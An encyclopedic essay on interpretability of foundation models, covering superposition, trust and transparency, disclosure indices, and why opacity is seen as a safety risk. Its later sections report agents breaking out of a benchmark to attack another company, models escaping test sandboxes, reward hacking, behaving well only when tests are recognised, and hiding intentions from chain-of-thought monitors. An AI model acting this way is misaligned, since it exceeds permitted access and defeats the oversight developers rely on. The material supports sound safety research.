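# Interpretability as a safety requirement for foundation models, and the gap between trust and transparency

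## Why a foundation model is hard to read

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model trained on broad data and then adapted, by its developer or others, to many tasks. Language models, which work on text, are the main kind, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them.

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report by more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University. They found "language model" too narrow, since the same approach already worked on images, speech and protein sequences. "General-purpose model" conveyed the range of uses, but not that such a model is unfinished until someone adapts it. "Foundation" conveys both, and also suggests that a flaw in the base model passes to everything built on it.

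The same report describes these models as emergent, meaning their behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". A traditional programmer specifies how to solve a task, whereas in machine learning a training procedure infers the method from examples. In foundation models, whole abilities can appear this way. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), could take on a new task from just a description in its prompt, although its developers had neither trained it to do so nor expected it. Models built this way are opaque, in that people can observe their outputs but cannot explain the computation behind them.

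### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the numbers in every list.

A typical layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. For each token, the model computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then mixes information from those tokens into the current token's list in those proportions. The list for "it" can then hold information about the noun that "it" refers to. The second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the list by a large grid of parameters, applies a simple non-linear function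 to each resulting number, multiplies the results by a second grid, and adds the output to the list. One common non-linear function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged.

An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. A neuron is a single position in such a list, usually in the middle of the MLP, just after the non-linear function. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Software uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

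The parameters, also called weights, start out random. In training, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes it, the model predicts the next word of a snippet of text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. Developers choose the data, the size of the model and the objective, but not the algorithm that the trained parameters carry out. In almost all cases they do not understand that algorithm either, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

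### Known parameters, unknown algorithm

A person who has all of a model's parameters has the information to reproduce its predictions by hand, given enough centuries. But she lacks a description of the computation that is short enough to understand and tells her what the model will do on an input she has not tried. Quanta Magazine compares having a language model's parameters and activations to having a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on every neuron, and all those numbers still "don't add up to an explanation".

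The gap exists even in tiny networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1 because the hours start again after 12. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12 if necessary. The researchers worked backwards from the weights and activations and found that the networks instead placed the numbers around a circle and used trigonometric identities to turn addition into rotation, although nobody had put any trigonometry into the training. They confirmed this with ablations, switching off parts of the computation to see what the network could no longer do.

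The task also does not determine which algorithm a network will learn. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two networks trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and followed the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. This procedure adds the angles of the two numbers on the circle and reads off the answer. The other network had its attention fixed at a constant value. It also arranged the numbers in a circle, but then seemed to average the two points, giving a point inside the circle. All pairs of numbers with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line is nearest. The lines cut the disc into slices, which is why the algorithm is called the Pizza.

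The Pizza method works poorly when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because they average to the centre, where all the slices meet. The network compensates by running several circles with different spacings in parallel. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. When the researchers isolated single circles in this network, a formula for the Pizza accounted for about 99% of the variation in its output scores, compared with about 75% for a Clock formula. They also report that small changes in settings or in the random starting values could change which algorithm a network learned, even with the same training data.

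Researchers still disagree about how best to describe these networks, even though the networks only do modular addition and every number in them is available. The circle seems secure, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. How the networks use the circle is less settled. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts several earlier attempts to say what such networks compute, then proposes a single abstract algorithm.

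The answers diverge further for real language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and concluded that they represent numbers on a helix and add by a version of the Clock. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of memorised rules spread over a small share of the neurons. Both papers rest on experiments that altered the models' internals and measured the effect. Both may be right about different models or different parts of the same computation, but nobody could have decided between them by looking at the parameters.

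### Three sources of opacity

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three forms of opacity in systems such as credit scoring, spam filters and search engines. A company or state may deliberately keep a system's workings secret, a person may lack the technical training to follow them, or they may be hard to understand because of the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate.

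All three forms apply to foundation models, and they have different remedies. Publishing a model's weights ends secrecy about the model itself, though the training data may stay private. Someone who lacks expertise can learn, or hire an expert. Neither remedy removes the third form. Nanda and colleagues, and later Zhong and colleagues, were experts with complete access to the networks they studied, but they still had to do original research to find out how those networks added two numbers.

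Foundation models are hard to read partly because of their size. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theoretical work on language models, points to parameter counts that now reach into the trillions and to behaviours that do not appear in smaller models. But size cannot be the only reason. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), by researchers mostly at the AI company Anthropic, studied a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons and described it as, in some sense, "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". That model was hard to read because of how it represented information.

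### Neurons and superposition

Many neurons in a network are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues mention a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in their own small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If each neuron responded to only one thing, such as dogs or French, a person could label them all and follow the computation from label to label. Some neurons do respond this way, particularly in models that classify images. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that attention heads, the larger units that work in parallel in the attention part of a layer, are polysemantic too.

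One explanation for why foundation models are hard to read is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the model represents in its activations, often as a direction. Only two directions can be at right angles to each other in two dimensions, so a model with two neurons can store a third feature only by giving it a direction that overlaps with at least one of the others.

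*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies this with a small network. The network compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions with a grid of weights W, then tries to recover the list with the same weights: x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is an adjustable offset. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is a triangle, with the features' directions 120 degrees apart. In this example, each direction is an arrow of length 1 and b is zero. To read a feature out, the network measures how far the stored point extends along that feature's arrow. A feature gives a reading of 1 along its own arrow and −0.5 along each of the other two, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. When several features are active, their readings add up.

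| Active features | Raw readout | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it perfectly, because the interference is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. When two are active, each appears at half its true strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel, and the network cannot distinguish this case from one where no features are active.

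Storing more features than dimensions works better when the features rarely occur together. Suppose each of the three is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others. Then only about one in twenty of the inputs that activate any feature will activate more than one, and errors are rare. If each is active half the time, more than half of such inputs suffer interference. Elhage and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave a network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

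The triangle also shows how polysemantic neurons can arise. If the two dimensions are two neurons, and the first arrow lies along the first of them, then the first neuron takes the value 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for either of the others. The second neuron is zero for the first feature, positive for the second and negative for the third. Neither neuron corresponds to a single feature, although the three features are distinct. The number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a space with more dimensions has room for far more features.

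All this comes from small networks and artificial data. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" how much would carry over to real networks. A later toy-model study, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), found that more frequent features tend to be better represented, and that weight decay, a standard training setting that keeps parameters small, changes the degree of superposition. Researchers still dispute whether the neurons of large language models are as tangled as the theory implies.

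### Interpretability

Interpretability is how well people can understand the internal computation that produces a model's behaviour, and also the research that seeks this understanding. Much of this research is about why a model made one particular decision, such as which parts of an image led it to answer "dog". Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model solves a whole class of problems. Sharkey and colleagues consider a network's mechanisms understood if someone can use knowledge of them to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. One approach is to reverse engineer the network by splitting it into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. The other is to start with a concept people already have and look for the parts of the network that correspond to it.

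Both routes are usually post-hoc, meaning that researchers try to explain a model after its developer has trained it in the ordinary way. Intrinsic interpretability means designing or training a model so that people can understand its computation. Small decision trees are an old example, because a person can follow the branches from question to answer. Concept-bottleneck models, a newer example, first estimate a set of concepts that people have named in advance, then base the final answer on those estimates.

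Bricken and colleagues tried an intrinsic approach to language models before abandoning it for a post-hoc one. They trained models to keep most neurons inactive, in some cases allowing only one to be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things. To explain why, the researchers consider a single neuron that can only be on or off and four equally common situations, each with a different next word. If the neuron is on for only one situation, the model predicts that word with certainty but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average error of about 0.8 on the measure language models usually train on. If the neuron is on for two situations, the model always guesses between two words, and the error falls to about 0.7. Training for accurate prediction therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. The researchers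 concluded that changing the architecture would not give each neuron in a language model a single meaning, but because their argument depends on this measure of error, they accepted that training on a different one might.

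## Trust, trustworthiness and transparency

The opacity of foundation models matters more when many people depend on them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) cites a Microsoft estimate that AI gained 1.2 billion consumer users in three years. Whether those people trust AI, whether it deserves their trust and whether anyone can inspect how it works are separate questions.

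Trust is a person's or institution's willingness to rely on a system when its failure could harm them. Trustworthiness is the system's actual ability to do what people rely on it to do. People can therefore trust a system that is not trustworthy, or withhold trust from one that is.

These definitions are close to those in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020), where a person trusts a model if she believes it can keep a particular "contract" and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. A contract is any behaviour the user expects, such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race. It has to be specific, because whether a model is trustworthy depends on what it is trusted to do. A model may, for example, sort common medical samples well and rare ones badly. Trust also requires risk, so a loan officer can trust a credit-scoring model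 only if she knows that a score could be wrong and that she would be worse off if it were.

Trust in a system is warranted if it exists because the system is trustworthy and would lapse if the system were not. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a polished interface. A company with a large budget may build both a good model and an attractive interface, so the two often go together. But a user who trusts the model because of its interface would keep trusting it if someone secretly made the model worse. Her trust is unwarranted, even if the model is good and never fails when she uses it. Researchers can therefore test whether trust is warranted by measuring how much people trust a model, changing how good it is, and measuring their trust again. The more closely their trust follows the change in quality, the more of it was warranted.

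When people trust a system more than its trustworthiness warrants, they misuse it by relying on it where it fails, and when they trust it too little, they leave a useful system unused. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) adds that trust can be appropriate without being warranted, as when a user's confidence happens to match the system's trustworthiness but is caused by something else.

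Jacovi and colleagues divide warranted trust into intrinsic and extrinsic. Trust is intrinsic when the user understands the model's true reasoning and finds that it matches her idea of good reasoning, as when people trust a doctor who backs her advice with respectable studies. Trust is extrinsic when it rests on behaviour, as with a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. A record is good evidence about the next case only if the earlier cases were like it, so extrinsic trust in a model is trust in the way people have evaluated it.

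### Whether trust requires transparency

The philosopher Warren von Eschenbach thinks that nobody can properly trust a system without some insight into how it decides. In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (2021), he distinguishes trust from mere reliance. A customer can rely on a barista to make coffee if the barista is competent. Trust makes a person vulnerable, so she also needs reason to believe that the other party will act on her behalf. Suppose a broker knows that a client cares about climate change but invests the client's money in coal. The client may get a good return and still have reason to feel betrayed. To judge whether someone is trustworthy, a person has to know something about how and why they act. Deep neural networks are opaque in this respect, so on his account people may judge them reliable but not trustworthy.

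Mitchell, also in *Philosophy & Technology*, rejects the conclusion. He grants that people can rarely understand completely how an AI works, but denies that this alone should prevent them from trusting it. His claim allows for other reasons to distrust it.

One of von Eschenbach's examples suggests that outside evidence can show more than his argument allows. Several US courts have used COMPAS, a commercial program, to predict whether offenders will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the program was much more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants as high risk than white defendants. Von Eschenbach acknowledges that later analyses questioned this finding, but comparing the predictions with what defendants went on to do was enough to raise a serious doubt about whether the program treated people equally.

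The disagreement depends largely on what the user expects. If she only expects accurate predictions, a good record can justify her trust. If she also expects the model to ignore race, tests can still help, for instance by comparing error rates between groups. But a record of outcomes is weaker evidence about the model's reasons, because the model can reach acceptable results in the tested cases for reasons the user would reject. Von Eschenbach wants a higher-level account of why a model reached its decision, of the kind that lets people trust one another without knowing anything about each other's neurons. He does not demand a complete description of the mechanism.

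### Disclosure and interpretability

Transparency means openness to inspection, but people use the word for two different things. One is disclosure, which is what a developer publishes about a model, its training and its use. The other is interpretability, which is how well people understand the model's workings.

Hayes, van de Poel and Steen treat transparency as a relation between a subject, an audience and a purpose. The information has to be available, accessible, understandable and relevant to that purpose. The published weights of a language model are available and accessible to anyone with enough storage, but no audience can understand them well enough to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

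Disclosure and interpretability come apart in ordinary technology as well as in AI.

| Case | Disclosure | Who can explain how it works | Main grounds for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Weights public, training data often private | Nobody, beyond fragments | Tests that outsiders can run for themselves |
| Closed model that its developer can partly read | Whatever the developer chooses to publish | The developer, in part | Tests, and the developer's word |
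| Drug with an unknown mechanism | Formula and trial results public | Nobody, beyond fragments | Clinical trials and years of use |
| Pocket calculator | Chip design often secret | Engineers, completely | Answers that anyone can check |

Researchers can experiment on the internals of open-weight models without asking permission. This makes interpretability research easier, but access to the weights does not in itself explain how a model works. Developers may also release the weights while withholding other information. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

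The developer of a closed model may understand some of the model's computation while its customers understand none. Jacovi and colleagues allow that an expert's opinion can justify a layperson's confidence, so customers can still trust the model by proxy. But they then have to decide whether to trust the expert, who in this case is also selling the model. Outsiders therefore have more reason to rely on a developer's interpretability findings when somebody independent can check them.

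Drugs are the best case for trusting something opaque. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still do not know exactly how it works. Trials and long experience justify their trust, provided that the trial patients resembled the ones they treat now. This condition is harder to meet for a foundation model. A drug has a few approved uses and its molecule stays the same, whereas people use a language model for almost anything and its developer may replace it within months. Software, unlike a molecule, can also detect when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test and reduced emissions only then.

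Few people could explain how a pocket calculator works, but this causes no trouble because engineers can explain it completely, everyone agrees on what a correct answer is, and a user who doubts a result can redo the sum on paper. Loi and a co-author connect trust with not monitoring. People have good reason to stop checking their calculators, but less reason to stop checking a chatbot's legal citations, since no engineer can vouch for the computation that produced them.

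People rely on foundation models for more than anyone can verify by inspecting how the models work. This is the gap between trust and transparency. Trust in the models can still be warranted, as it is for lithium, which doctors prescribe for bipolar disorder without fully understanding how it works. But nearly all the justification has to come from the models' behaviour, and it can be no better than the tests and records of that behaviour.

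### What people say and what they do

Survey answers about trust are a poor guide to how much people depend on AI. Von Eschenbach cites the 2020 Edelman Trust Barometer, an international opinion survey, in which fewer than half of respondents in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Ireland reported trusting AI. Worldwide, 44% believed its use would have a positive impact. The survey predates ChatGPT, so respondents had different systems in mind from the ones people use now. Still, low trust in 2020 did not prevent AI from reaching the 1.2 billion consumer users that Wan and colleagues cite for 2025.

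*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, by Everett, Claessens and colleagues, distinguishes trusting behaviour from trust itself. A person may use a chatbot because her employer requires it, because little is at stake, or because she plans to check the answer. The number of users is therefore weak evidence of how many people trust the system. Survey questions about "AI" don't specify a task, so the answers can't show whether respondents are trusting AI with something it can do.

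### Explanations and misplaced reliance

A company could narrow the gap by improving its model, giving people better evidence about it, or making them feel more confident in it. The last option raises trust without making the model more trustworthy. Jacovi and colleagues mention research in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy. They also cite an experiment in which data scientists developed unwarranted trust despite having some mathematical understanding of the models.

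Explanations can have the same effect. An explanation is faithful if it reports the computation that actually produced the output. Suppose a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, but the explanation cites her income. That explanation is unfaithful, even if it sounds reasonable and her income is low. Anyone who checks the decision against it will approve reasoning the model did not use. A chatbot's explanation of its answer is further output from the same model, and Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that it remains unclear whether such stated reasoning is faithful.

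In principle, a good explanation can make even a poor model useful. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation reveals that the model tends to be right about one group of cases and wrong about another, the user can anticipate its errors and decide when to follow it, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

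Experiments have mostly failed to find this benefit for ordinary users. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, a simple model that multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds the results.

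The first experiment divided 1,250 crowd workers into five groups. One group had no model. The other four had a model that used either two properties of an apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and the researchers either showed its multipliers or presented it as a black box. These four groups saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in their behavior had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

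After ten practice apartments, each participant was shown twelve new ones. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were unusual in having more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

People who saw the multipliers of the two-property model were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But they did not follow it significantly more closely on ordinary apartments, although its predictions were more accurate than theirs. On the odd apartments, people who could see the multipliers were less likely to correct the model's mistake than people who saw a black box.

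The likely reason is information overload. In a later experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the difference between the clear and black-box groups essentially disappeared. In another, participants gave an estimate before they saw the model, and those who then saw its multipliers corrected its mistakes better than participants who saw the multipliers in the earlier experiments. The numbers seem to have distracted participants from the apartment itself, and a better interface could partly fix this.

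In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) identified a weakness in earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations, which was that the AI was usually much more accurate than the people. In one of them, on deceptive hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. Anything that made participants defer to the AI would have raised their scores, and letting the AI decide every case would have raised them further.

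Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The study's 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that most influenced its answer.

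People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. But explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the confidence figure. They often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Explaining the alternative answer whenever the AI was unsure, to encourage doubt, did not significantly improve accuracy either, though there were signs that it shifted people's agreement with the AI in the right direction.

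The result resembles a failed test for warranted trust, because the explanations led people to accept more of the AI's answers whether or not they were right. If the explanations had helped people to judge the AI, they would have accepted more of its correct answers and fewer of its wrong ones.

Both experiments predate ChatGPT and mostly used far simpler models. Their participants also had little to lose. The apartment study's first experiment paid a flat $2.50, and under Jacovi and colleagues' definition, trust requires risk. Strictly, then, the experiments measured how laypeople rely on AI when the stakes are low. They provide little evidence about a specialist who spends weeks examining one model for a hidden flaw.

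These studies do show that a faithful explanation does not necessarily help people catch a model's errors. The explanation in the apartment study was completely faithful, because the multipliers of a linear regression are its entire computation, yet people caught fewer errors with it. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, human experts wrote some of the explanations. Such an explanation may be a good argument for the AI's answer, but it cannot show how the AI reached it. Fluent prose from a language model carries a similar danger, because readers can judge whether an argument is convincing much more easily than whether it is faithful.

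### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Developers can also respond to the gap by disclosing more. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by researchers at Stanford and other US universities, tracks how much they disclose. For the third edition, published in December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest the results.

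Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as training data, the pay of data workers, computing power and energy. Another 30 concern the model and its release, including its architecture, its tested capabilities and risks, and whether outsiders can reproduce those tests. The remaining 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model, what the developer forbids and how it reports incidents. On average, companies earned 9.2 of the 34 points for inputs, 13.8 of the 30 for the model and 17.8 of the 36 for its use.

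The overall average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. In the middle, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Publishing a model's weights earns only one point and does not guarantee openness about anything else. Among developers of open-weight models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

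| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 |

The fall since 2024 is hard to interpret. Stanford University (2025) noted in its announcement that this was the first edition to update the original indicators. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Some had become stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now had to list the ones it had specifically optimised for after the initial training. The mix of companies also changed, and all those included in 2024 had submitted reports.

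However, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was among the top three companies. Wan and colleagues also describe companies that declined to take part, one of which replied that this type of transparency was not appropriate for a company focused on business customers.

A company could score 100 and its model would still be opaque, because no indicator covers how the model computes an output. The closest indicators require a detailed description of the architecture, the training objectives, the weights, and code that lets others train and run the model. Another measures whether users can see the intermediate tokens, the text that some models produce before their final answer, but that text may not accurately describe the computation.

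A company can only publish an explanation of its model if it has one, and adding disclosure indicators would not remove this limit. A perfect score on the indicators would give outsiders much of what they need to study the model, but they would still have to work out its algorithm, as Nanda and colleagues had to with their modular addition networks.

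## Why opacity is thought to endanger safety

If the case for trusting a foundation model rests almost entirely on its behaviour, a developer has to show that the model is safe mainly by testing it. Many AI safety researchers think this is not enough. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A capable model can have harmful dispositions that nobody intended.
2. Behavioural tests cannot rule them out.
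3. Nobody can rely on the model's own account of its reasoning.
4. The model's internals hold evidence that its behaviour does not.

Therefore, assuring people that a model is safe requires interpretability.

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, even if those circumstances have not yet come up. A model that would give a password to anyone claiming to be its developer has that disposition before anybody makes the claim.

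Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the fullest statement of the argument by a developer in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025. He traces several dangers to opacity. Developers cannot predict harmful behaviour from mechanisms they do not understand, so they struggle to rule it out. They also cannot systematically block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Businesses avoid using models where a few mistakes would be very harmful, and lenders may be unable to use them for mortgage decisions that legally require an explanation.

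Opacity also makes it hard to establish how dangerous the models are. When Amodei wrote, the case for expecting AI to deceive people or seek power was mostly theoretical, because nobody could look inside a model and catch it "red-handed". Some people found the theory thoroughly convincing and others found it laughable, and he sympathised with both. He thought decisive evidence was most likely to come from interpretability. Amodei has a commercial interest in interpretability, since he writes that Anthropic will try to gain an advantage from it, but readers can judge his premises without relying on his word.

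### Dispositions nobody intended

Training can reward behaviour that the developer did not intend. For example, a developer training a model to write code may reward it whenever the code passes automatic checks. The model can then earn the same reward by writing correct code or by fooling the checks.

The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) listed misaligned goals and deception among the risks of autonomous AI. Amodei knew of experiments in which models trained in a somewhat artificial way lied or deceived, but he saw no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions.

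An incident in July 2026 provided stronger evidence that models can acquire harmful dispositions by accident. OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness and retrieve some data as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

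About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, understood that OpenAI had not built this model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. The agents also had instructions to use only the specified weakness. The incident therefore supports the claim that a capable model can do serious harm that its developer did not intend.

The incident provides less support for the idea that models secretly want power. Amodei had distinguished "cheating on the test" from a general intention to deceive people to gain power, and METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to cheat. They still broke into another company's systems in the attempt.

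### What tests can rule out

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of its uses, and each test is an independent random sample of those uses. The chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 10,000 tests, it drops to 5% when p is about 0.0003. A developer who sees no failures in 10,000 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails at most about 3 times in 10,000, which still allows about 300 failures in a million uses.

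For n tests, the same calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), which equals 5% when pn is about 3.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 |

A failure rate of three hundred in a million would hardly matter if the failures were wrong restaurant opening times, but it would matter if they were break-ins at other companies. A developer would need about three billion tests without a failure to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a billion, and each test could be long, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran for days on a single task.

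The calculation also assumes that users encounter failures by chance. Someone who wants to jailbreak a model searches for prompts that make it fail and can then reuse them. A prompt that would come up once in a billion random tests may work every time for a person who knows it. Amodei points out that there are a huge number of possible jailbreaks, and that developers can discover one only by trying it.

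A further assumption is that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. This can fail if the model has evaluation awareness, meaning that it internally recognises that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Recognising a test is harmless if the model still acts as it would elsewhere, but not if it behaves well only because it has recognised the test, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did.

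Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests, behaves perfectly in those, and never mistakes real use for a test. Of 10,000 tests, only about 100 provide evidence about real use. The upper limit on the failure rate therefore rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100, or up to 30,000 failures in a million uses. If the model recognises every test, testing sets no upper limit, however many tests are run. The developer may not know how many tests the model has recognised, because it can recognise a test without saying so, although researchers have begun to look for signs of this in models' activations.

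Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in late 2026. The company ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing agents. In most of them, the model could succeed only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But no other recent Claude model voiced suspicion of being in a test as often as Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards.

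The improvement could mean that the newer model is less inclined to break out, or that it is better at spotting a trap. Claude Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often but still had a rate of only 3.3%, so stated suspicion probably does not explain the whole improvement, though unstated suspicion might explain more of it. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, but acknowledged that the model's suspicion makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

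Developers can reduce the problem by making tests more like ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding tool. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tasks are presumably harder for a model to recognise as tests than contrived temptations are, but they are also less likely to include the rare situation that would bring out a dangerous disposition.

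Developers can also monitor the model in use. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers. Monitoring doesn't require predicting what a model will do, but someone has to notice misbehaviour in time to stop it. That is much easier if the model writes down its plans.

### What models write about their reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text were always faithful to the model's actual reasoning, developers could learn a model's motives by reading it and would have much less need to study its activations.

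A model's stated reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to answer (A), but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead justified the answer on other grounds.

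In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models trained to reason at length. They added a hint to each question and looked at cases where the model had evidently used it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and using a hint takes so little reasoning that a model can do it without writing the step down.

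*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by researchers from several AI companies and research institutes, argues that harder tasks may be different. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take before it produces the next token. To do a longer computation, it has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back. A model planning something complicated may therefore have to write down part of the plan.

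A chain of thought is monitorable if an observer can use it to detect misbehaviour, which is a weaker condition than faithfulness. A monitor can catch an agent planning to delete its logs without knowing everything else that influenced the agent. The position paper, whose co-authors included several OpenAI researchers, bases its case for monitoring on this weaker condition. According to Gizmodo, the co-authors considered the method valuable but "fragile". A developer who penalises a model for writing down bad intentions may teach it to leave them out of the text while still acting on them. New designs might also let models do long computations entirely in their activations.

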